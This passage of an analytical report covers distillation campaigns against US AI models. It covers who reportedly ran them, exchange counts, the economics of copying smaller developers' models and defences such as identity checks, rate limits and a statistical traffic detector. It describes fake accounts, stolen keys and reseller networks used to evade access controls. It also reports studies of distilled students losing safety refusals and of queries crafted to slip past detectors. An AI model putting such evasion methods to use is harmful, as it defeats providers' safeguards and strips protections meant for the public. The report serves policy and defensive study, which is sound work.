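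OpenAI was a little more specific in a February 2026 letter to the China committee of the House of Representatives. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil US models, partly through new and better hidden methods. OpenAI had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. These user accounts show who was sending the queries, but not what DeepSeek did with the answers. Google reported an attack on Gemini in the same month, and Lawfare puts the attack at 100,000 queries.

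Anthropic published much larger figures that February. It said three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

MiniMax's requests were mainly about programming and tool use. Moonshot's also covered data analysis, image understanding and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against set criteria, as a reward model would. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are enough to be useful for these purposes, since it trained its own reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer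 conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Investigators commonly attribute cyberattacks this way, but outsiders cannot repeat the work because Anthropic's announcement does not include the underlying records.

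Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted the best available teacher model and could switch to a new one without rebuilding its systems. The switch proves little by itself, since many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day. It counts against MiniMax mainly because the accounts and the product plans also suggest distillation.

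### The trade in access and transcripts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers use Claude through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which control large numbers of accounts and sell access to anyone who pays. The resellers open many of these accounts under false identities and sometimes use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and served unrelated customers alongside the developers.

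Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell the transcripts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't have to query the teacher model itself, so closing its accounts would not cut off its supply.

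Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models'. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live passwords for a government database. A ministry that used either company's hosted service could therefore have been sending its documents to the United States without knowing. The ministry could avoid this by running the company's open weights on its own machines.

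Xiaomi reportedly replayed its users' past sessions through Claude to produce better training examples. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to gather those sessions, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending.

### What the exchange counts include

Anthropic's September figures cover seven Chinese developers, with counts for five of them. The daily averages below are simple divisions.

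| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February.

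Alibaba's total also grew. In an earlier letter to two senators, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. The later figure covers different months, and Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a summer surge could explain much of the increase. Anthropic may also have traced more accounts to Alibaba after sending the letter.

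Not every exchange becomes a training example. Z.AI made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, but used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. An agent working on a single programming task may need dozens of exchanges. But even if only 1 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges became training examples, it would have had 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen and Llama models.

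Anthropic says that Alibaba used the reasoning it collected from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in three generations of Qwen, from 3.5 to 3.7. Z.AI ran a narrower campaign before it released GLM-5.3. Its researchers wrote hacking exercises based on public vulnerabilities and sent them to another US company's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results.

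### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he blamed mostly China-based actors, but he named no company. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, which agrees with the laboratory results above.

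The most detailed government accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. StepFun wanted coding and agent abilities for its Step 4 model, while Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue and software engineering. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

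Some of the advisory's details about DeepSeek cannot be right. The agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after both.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8 months before |
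| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 month after |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 4 months after |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 6 months after |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 months after |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 7 months after |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 8 months after |

DeepSeek reused both names for later versions, updating R1 in May 2025 and releasing V3.2 that December. It could therefore have used answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the revised R1 and from GPT-5 in V3.2. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the revised R1, and after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them. The agencies probably merged findings about several DeepSeek models into one list. DeepSeek may well have distilled OpenAI's models for the original R1, since Microsoft's observations date from 2024, but the advisory is not a reliable account of how DeepSeek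 made that model.

The entry on Moonshot has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose outputs Moonshot could have trained on without an OpenAI account. The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reports that Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July.

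Moonshot would have had less than four weeks of access to Fable 5 before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable 5 arrived in June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the export directive kept it offline from 12 June to 1 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training, but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.AI's. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the agencies' entry on Moonshot does not explain how they know.

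### Whether distillation is the "critical core"

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The exchange counts alone cannot support so strong a claim. Suppose that every exchange in Alibaba's campaign, by far the largest, produced 4,000 tokens of training text:

151 million × 4,000 ≈ 600 billion tokens

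That is about 4 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Apertus. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count would come to 0.004 per cent. These percentages understate the effect, because a worked solution used in post-training changes a model's behaviour far more than the same amount of web text. But the counts would be the same whether American answers were indispensable or only saved a few months. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers.

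There is also good evidence that these companies do original work, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and the model design that SK Telecom borrowed from DeepSeek.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, 150,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $9,000, which would hardly change the total. The agencies may mean what DeepSeek would have paid to produce equally good data without a teacher model, but they don't estimate that amount. DeepSeek acknowledged a more important omission in its own report: the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

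Better evidence that some Chinese developers depend on distillation came in November 2026, when Reuters reported that stronger safeguards against it had helped slow two of them. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on anonymous sources. According to the report, Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but fell behind, partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot, which the safeguards had also slowed, began distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

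A company that looks for a replacement teacher model clearly values having one. But Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in November, and a shortage of computing power could cause further delays. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. Moonshot's next major model might not appear until mid-2027.

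Anthropic's wording in February was more cautious than the agencies'. It said that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which fits the reported delays well. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the question, because it supports export controls on chips and can cite distillation to answer people who see China's progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other US models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Because this evidence comes from Chinese sources, it is hard to believe that Americans made the practice up, though the review doesn't establish how much any one model gained.

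### China's denial and the charge of double standards

The Chinese embassy dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its design. On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no actual evidence or legal basis, and pointed to the very short interval between the releases of US and Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The timing is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable 5, but not to claims about Claude models that had been available for months.

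The ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September. It again called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a normal and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also accused US companies of abusing their market position by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry did not address the false identities or stolen access keys, whose use would be improper even if the restrictions were unfair.

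The ministry counters that US companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has said that it did. Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company trained Inkling from scratch but used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. This shows that American developers also find other companies' outputs useful, but it is a poor parallel to the alleged campaigns because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights and Thinking Machines disclosed what it did. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may originally have come from Anthropic.

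Critics' stronger complaint about double standards is that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Computer Weekly reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York.

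This weakens Anthropic's moral case against training on someone else's work without permission, because the company would have to explain why its models' answers deserve more protection than the books those models were trained on. Its objection to fake accounts and stolen access keys is stronger, since using them would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers. None of this makes Anthropic's account of the campaigns less likely to be true.

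### Developers in other countries

Every campaign described above targeted American models, but the dispute also affects the many developers elsewhere who build on Chinese models. If Anthropic is right about Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, anyone who adapts those versions benefits from Claude's reasoning without querying Claude. These developers also rely on companies that US officials have threatened with sanctions. The November chip rule reaches further, adding licence requirements for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

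OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build imitation frontier models also applies to customers outside China. A Korean or Swiss developer that paid for an account under its own name would still break the rules if it trained a competing model on the answers.

Because these reports focus on American developers, they give little indication of how often anyone copies smaller developers' models. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing request data across thousands of accounts, with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. A national developer with a free API and a small security team could easily miss 150,000 queries spread over several hundred accounts.

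## When a smaller developer's model is worth copying

Copiers can download capable open-weight models for free. Sending 150,000 queries to a national developer's API is therefore worthwhile only if the resulting copy improves on the best of these models, in some way the copier cares about, by enough to justify the cost and risk.

### The copier's decision

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a competitor who can buy answers from an established company, train on them and sell the result. If the competitor decides against this, it stays out of the market. A real copier can also use a free model, and once that option is included, copying pays when:

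(1 − d) × G > Q + T + d × S

G is the gain, or how much more the copy is worth to the copier than the best freely available model. Q is the cost of the queries, and T is the cost of training, including staff. The chance of detection is d, and the resulting penalty is S. The inequality multiplies G by (1 − d) because Sen and colleagues assume that a regulator forces a detected copier out of the market.

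The gain depends on how good the copy becomes. Sen and colleagues assume that its quality q rises with the number of tokens n in the purchased answers:

q(n) = q_max − k / n^t

q_max is a ceiling that the copy approaches but never reaches, and k and t determine how quickly it approaches. The ceiling is lower than the original's quality, on the reasoning that a student cannot extract more information than the teacher contains. In one illustration t is 0.1, so halving the remaining distance to the ceiling takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as many tokens. Real copies can do worse than this, since Liu and colleagues found that extra queries sometimes lowered a student's scores.

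A free API, like the one LG offers for K-EXAONE 2.5, removes the cost of querying the model, but the copier cannot earn anything by selling an inferior version when customers already get the original for free. Copying then makes sense only for the copier's own use or to add an ability to another product.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the best free model scores 60 on a general test, a national model scores 50, and a copy cannot score higher than the national model. The copy would score at least 10 points below the free model, so G is negative. Copying would not be worthwhile even if the queries and training cost nothing and detection were impossible. Most general-purpose national models are in this position. Even South Korea's highest-scoring model in August scored below about five open-weight models.

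Now suppose a developer keeps a shipbuilding model closed, having trained it on shipyards' own records. The best free model answers 50 per cent of a rival yard's questions correctly, the national model 80 per cent and a copy 70 per cent. If each extra percentage point is worth $50,000 to the rival, G is $1 million. Let queries cost $20,000 and training $80,000, with a 10 per cent chance of detection and a $2 million penalty:

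0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

$20,000 + $80,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $300,000

The rival comes out $600,000 ahead on average. To remove that profit through the penalty alone, a regulator would have to set it at $8 million:

($900,000 − $100,000) / 0.1 = $8,000,000

If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, a penalty of $800,000 would be enough. Sen and colleagues prove that some finite penalty always deters copying in their mathematical model, provided the risk of detection rises in a suitably regular way with the amount copied. But a copier in another country may never pay a fine and may keep using the copied AI model even after the copying becomes public. Then d and S no longer matter, and the rival compares a gain of $1 million with costs of $100,000.

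### What national developers hold

The two cases differ mainly in whether the copier can get something similar for free, and the same test applies to everything else a national developer owns.

| What the developer holds | Risk from queries | Risk from theft or insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None, because the file is free | None |
| Language and cultural data | Distillation copies some of the skill, and special queries can recover some of the text | Theft of the dataset |
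| Closed specialist models | Distillation, if outsiders have access | Theft of the weights |
| Unreleased models | None until the developer opens an API | Theft of the weights |
| Post-training methods | Distillation copies the results but not the recipe | Leaked code, or staff who leave |
| Customer queries | Slight, unless the developer trains on them | Theft of logs, or resale by intermediaries |

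Parameter recovery, which yields only a model's last layer, adds little to any of these risks.

Extracting a model gains a copier nothing if its developer has already published the weights, as with A.X K1. Anyone can download A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, run it privately and train a student model on its full output probabilities, which no commercial API would reveal.

The developer also gives up control over how a published model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. A restrictive licence may even give someone a reason to distil a published model, in the hope that the terms won't apply to the student model.

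Open release can also undercut a copier who has already entered the market. Sen and colleagues show that an established company can always drive out the copier, at least for a time, by releasing a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. A private company would do this only if the revenue it regained covered the cost of the new version. A publicly funded developer doesn't need to make a profit, so it can publish the weights and leave the copier with nothing to sell.

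Language and cultural data may be harder to replace than the model itself. CNAS finds that only one in five of the governments it tracks funds a project with an explicit data component, so a good collection in a less common language may have few substitutes. A foreign company could make its own model more fluent by distilling a model trained on that collection, but it usually wouldn't obtain the text itself.

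In an experiment in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker planted 100 poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune a small Qwen model. With up to 1,000 queries for each topic, the attacker then recovered about 19 per cent of the fine-tuning instructions almost word for word. A project that accepts contributions from the public is therefore more exposed to this attack than one that buys its text from publishers.

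**Closed specialist models** come closest to the shipbuilding example. In the first half of 2026, South Korea launched a model for shipbuilding and Taiwan launched one for finance. France has a programme for military AI. CNAS points out that such industries often have proprietary data, which makes a model hard to replace with a free one.

A financial model that banks can query is at risk of distillation, while a defence model on an isolated network is exposed mainly to theft and insiders. An enemy might also want a copy to practise attacks on, and the weight file is much more useful for that than a distilled model.

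South Korea's planned cyber model has a further weakness because it will be a fine-tuned version of an existing national model. If that model's weights are public, a copier can start from them and only has to reproduce what the security training added.

Copying a specialist model is cheap, but the copy may not be very good. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) spent about $12 training Llama 3 on 25,000 answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. They describe the result as a high-fidelity copy, but their measurements don't support this. On a measure of word-by-word similarity in meaning to Meditron's answers, Llama 3 scored 0.50 before this training and 0.42 after it. On a second measure, which compares whole answers, its score rose only from 0.32 to 0.35.

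Unreleased models have no public interface, so outsiders can obtain them only through theft or a leak. Their value to a thief also falls quickly. If the developer plans to publish the weights in three months, the thief gains only three months of early access, and free alternatives may overtake the model in that time.

**Post-training methods** are often public. SK Telecom, for example, has described how it trained A.X K1 to answer with or without a reasoning trace, which included merging two models and further reinforcement learning. If a developer keeps its methods secret, a copier can't discover them by querying the model, but can gain some of their benefit by training on its answers. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report from France's Mistral, compares two internal versions of one of the company's models as teachers. The version with extra training on human preferences always produced substantially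 better students.

**Customer queries** show what people want from a model and make good training prompts, so some resellers save and sell them. An outsider who queries the model will not see other customers' questions unless the developer has trained the model on them. When the customers are government offices, the confidential documents in the logs matter far more than the logs' value as training data.

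### Whether anyone would copy a model behind the frontier

The campaigns against leading US companies suggest that copiers go after the best models. A copier who can access Claude has little reason to copy a weaker general model. Smaller developers may also be falling further behind. Ryu Je-myung, the South Korean vice minister, said in October that the gap to the frontier had widened since April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

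A weaker model is sometimes a better teacher than a stronger one. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that models trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, scored 1.9 points higher in programming and 2.6 points higher in mathematics than those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests. Mistral also got better pretraining results when it distilled from its small model than from its larger, more capable one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even a teacher weaker than the student can help during pretraining.

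The evidence is mixed. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 as teachers on a fixed set of prompts, and found QwQ-32B the worst and the newer DeepSeek-R1 the best. More importantly, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 both have open weights. If a weaker teacher is good enough, a copier can choose among many free ones and doesn't need to extract a closed national model. These experiments show that a student can learn from a weaker model, contrary to the assumption in the first worked case, but they give little reason to extract a closed one.

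A better reason to copy a smaller developer's model is that it can do something few other models can. The canton of Ticino's version of Apertus translates better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well behind the frontier, and a competing supplier might well want that ability. The supplier would have to steal the model file or find an insider to help, though, because the canton runs the model on its own machines.

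A programme's aims can also make its models more attractive to copy. Nam reports that South Korea's existing competition is due to shift towards models for particular industries. That could give copiers a reason to extract the teams' models, which they don't have now. The separate frontier programme could have the same effect, but only if its model is better than every free model at something and its developers withhold the weights. If the model only equals the leading Chinese open ones, a copier can download one of those instead, even if South Korea keeps its own closed.

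A copier may also settle for an easier target, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google's and Meta's models. A smaller developer with a good closed model and few defences could also attract copiers, because access would cost less and detection would be less likely. No such case is publicly known yet.

### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic argues that a model built by unauthorised distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though its announcement includes no measurements. This must be true of the filters that many hosted models use to block dangerous requests or answers. These filters are separate programs, so a model trained to imitate the original's text cannot acquire them.

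Refusals are more complicated because the model itself writes them. Copiers mostly ask harmless questions, so the answers they collect contain few refusals to learn from. Training on those answers may also weaken the refusals that the student model learned from its original developer. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward model, which was itself trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the Llama and Qwen students it made from R1.

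Several studies have measured the effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested R1's largest Llama student, and *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six R1 students in Chinese. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled small models on ordinary instructions, once in plain text and once in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used teachers from the same family as the students and up to 1,000 harmless prompts.

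| Study | Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, general safety test | Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 54% |
| *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* | Six R1 students | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Budathoki and colleagues, chat format | Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 51% |
| Budathoki and colleagues, plain text | Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 19% |
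| König and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1% (teacher) | 2% |
| König and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 4% (teacher) | 6% |
| Jahan and Sun | Llama 3 8B | 46% | 86% |

The tests differ, so only the change within each row means much. Refusals usually weakened, but by very different amounts. Budathoki and colleagues' two Gemma students had the same teacher and examples and differed only in format, yet their rates were 19 and 51 per cent. Plain text was not always safe either, since it raised a Llama student's rate from 12 to 30 per cent on another test. Someone copying a model could therefore lose most of its refusals, or almost none, through a technical choice made for other reasons.

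Jahan and Sun's result looks the most alarming but is the least reliable. It comes from only 50 prompts, and the figures for the teacher are hard to reconcile: Meditron supposedly gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the prompts, yet a classifier judged 66 per cent of its responses unsafe. On 5,000 automatically generated prompts, the copy was unsafe 65 per cent of the time and the original Llama 3 48 per cent. The copy was still clearly less safe than the original, but the gap was less than half as large as on the 50 prompts.

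The Chinese-language study is the exception, since R1's students gave fewer harmful answers than the models they started from, though they were about two points less accurate at identifying risky content. Additional safety training then halved the rate of harmful answers to 1.6 per cent. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that developers can also use distillation to teach refusals. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the student did not pick up that excessive caution. Anthropic is right that safeguards often weaken, but a copier can choose to keep them.

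A teacher model with poor safeguards can pass this weakness on to its student even through harmless text. When König and colleagues altered the Qwen teacher so that it answered 92 per cent of harmful requests, a student trained only on its harmless answers complied with 60 per cent of such requests. A developer that distils from another country's model should therefore test whether the student refuses harmful requests, as well as read the training data.

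Strong safeguards do not fully contain sensitive abilities either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a protected frontier model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of the open model's gap in one hazardous field.

The extra danger from extracting a national developer's model depends on what the developer has already released. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the safeguards out of them, so extraction adds nothing to the risk of misuse. A copy of South Korea's closed cyber model may add little to what criminals can already do with Kimi K3, but if the model's training data describes unrepaired flaws in Korean systems, even a mediocre copy could help someone attack those systems.

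### What the public would lose

If someone copies a government's model, the government can still run it, and the engineers still know how to build the next one. The government can lose the advantage of being the only owner, but this matters only if it was counting on that advantage.

Switzerland's Apertus exists so that others can use and adapt it, and its many derivative models are a sign that the money was well spent. South Korea's government, by contrast, hopes for returns on its stake in the country's frontier programme. A rival that copied a closed model for a few thousand dollars and undercut its price would directly reduce those returns.

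Some of what the developer loses would go to users as lower prices. Sen and colleagues show that distillation can leave users better off by adding a competitor, and that penalties strong enough to stop it let the original company charge monopoly prices. Unlike a private company, a government has to count both the loss and the benefit to users, since its citizens paid for the model and are also among its customers. But if the copier sells mainly abroad, those citizens bear the loss without getting the lower prices.

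## Access control, detection and altered outputs

The developer of a hosted model can defend it against copying by checking who its customers are, limiting how much each account can query the model, withholding some information from answers, looking for signs of copying, and changing what suspected copiers receive. All of these measures also affect honest users, who far outnumber copiers on almost any service.

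### Identity checks and tiered access

Copiers who need hundreds of accounts depend on easy registration. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies behind the September 2026 advisory want AI companies to verify account holders' identities more strictly. A verified company name or payment card is harder for a copier to obtain than an email address, and the developer can compare these details across accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends matching account, payment, network and request records to find a single operator behind several accounts. A free API produces no payment records, so its developer has fewer records to match.

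Stricter identity checks would not have stopped all the campaigns against Anthropic, because some resellers used access keys stolen from legitimate companies, which would have passed any check. Checks also keep out some honest users, including people who don't want to submit a passport scan to try a chatbot and foreign students whose documents the system doesn't accept.

Tiered access limits this harm. A developer might give anyone with an email address a small daily allowance and reserve higher limits, detailed reasoning or a specialist model for verified customers. The developer of a shipbuilding model with 30 corporate customers can give access only under contract, so it would know every account holder by name, unlike the operator of a free public chatbot.

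### Rate and spending limits

A usage limit on each account forces someone copying a model to open more accounts or take longer. How much this helps depends on how hard accounts are to open. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Some accounts must have made far more, but a limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop a programmer who uses the model heavily for a few weeks.

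Spending limits have the same weakness. A dataset of 800,000 answers, like DeepSeek's, costs about $3,200. If each account could spend only $50 a month, a copier would need 64 accounts to collect the dataset in a month:

$3,200 / $50 = 64

Buying 64 verified company identities is much harder than registering 64 email addresses. Among honest customers, limits most affect those with large one-off jobs, such as an archive that wants to summarise 100,000 documents. The developer can raise the limit on request and ask what the job is. A limit that allows normal use will not stop someone who needs only 1,000 good answers.

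### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

If an API stops returning token probabilities, or stops customers from combining them with adjusted scores, the cheap method of computing a model's last layer no longer works. The developer can usually make either change in the API's settings. Some honest customers would be affected, because their software uses the probabilities to estimate the reliability of a model's answer and passes doubtful cases to a person. The developer could keep the feature for verified customers who ask for it. These restrictions do not protect against copiers who train on the text of the answers.

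In Jiang's experiments, withholding the model's working more than halved the student model's score in mathematics. Cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens had little effect in any subject, presumably because many answers were shorter than that or had the useful part near the start.

The cost to honest users depends on why they asked. A pupil who wants to learn how to solve an equation gets little from "42", and an engineer cannot check a calculation without seeing the steps. Jiang defines the cost of a defence as the proportional drop in the teacher's own scores on the same three tests:

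cost = 1 − (score of the altered answers / score of the original answers)

A correct answer to a mathematics problem scores just as well on this measure without its working, so the measure does not capture the main disadvantage of removing the working. If a developer hides only the raw reasoning trace and shows a short explanation, users lose less, but the model is also less protected against copying.

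### How a traffic detector works

A single copying query usually looks like any other question, so detectors examine many queries at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whether a batch of incoming queries differs from the service's normal traffic. Their detector first uses a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, arranged so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then gives every pair of queries a similarity between 0 and 1 and computes a statistic called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

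MMD² = average similarity within the normal batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches

Suppose the average similarity within normal traffic is 0.60. Queries in a new ordinary batch should be about as similar to one another and to normal traffic, so the result is close to zero. A copier who concentrates on one subject sends queries that are more similar to one another, say 0.80, and less similar to normal traffic, say 0.50. The result is 0.60 + 0.80 − (2 × 0.50) = 0.40.

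The detector sets its threshold for suspicious results without any examples of copying. It compares 1,000 pairs of normal batches and chooses the value that 95 per cent of the pairs stay below. About 5 per cent of normal batches should therefore exceed the threshold, and 5.3 per cent did when the detector compared each new batch with a single normal one. Averaging 20 comparisons reduced false alarms to 0.3 per cent, because one unusual normal batch then had much less influence.

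The researchers tested 14 pairings of copying queries with normal ones, in batches of 1,500. The copying queries came from four published methods and included medical questions, questions in fixed templates and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included medical questions that people had asked ChatGPT, reading-comprehension questions, film reviews and news articles. The researchers then mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions and ran six other detectors on the same batches. The table shows the results for MMD and three of the others. The Mahalanobis method measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries, and PRADA examines the distances between neighbouring queries.

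| Detector | False alarms on normal batches | Detected at 5% copying queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method was best at finding copying queries when they made up only 5 per cent of a batch, but it also flagged one normal batch in seven. The researchers had to adapt PRADA and SEAT, which came from research on image models. In its original form, PRADA raised an alarm on 51.6 per cent of normal users and 49.0 per cent of copiers, so its alarms did not help the provider distinguish between them.

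Copiers who chose their queries to look more normal escaped the MMD detector somewhat more often. In the one pairing tested this way, detection at 5 per cent fell from 84 per cent to between 70 and 78 per cent, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76 per cent to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, the detector still caught every batch.

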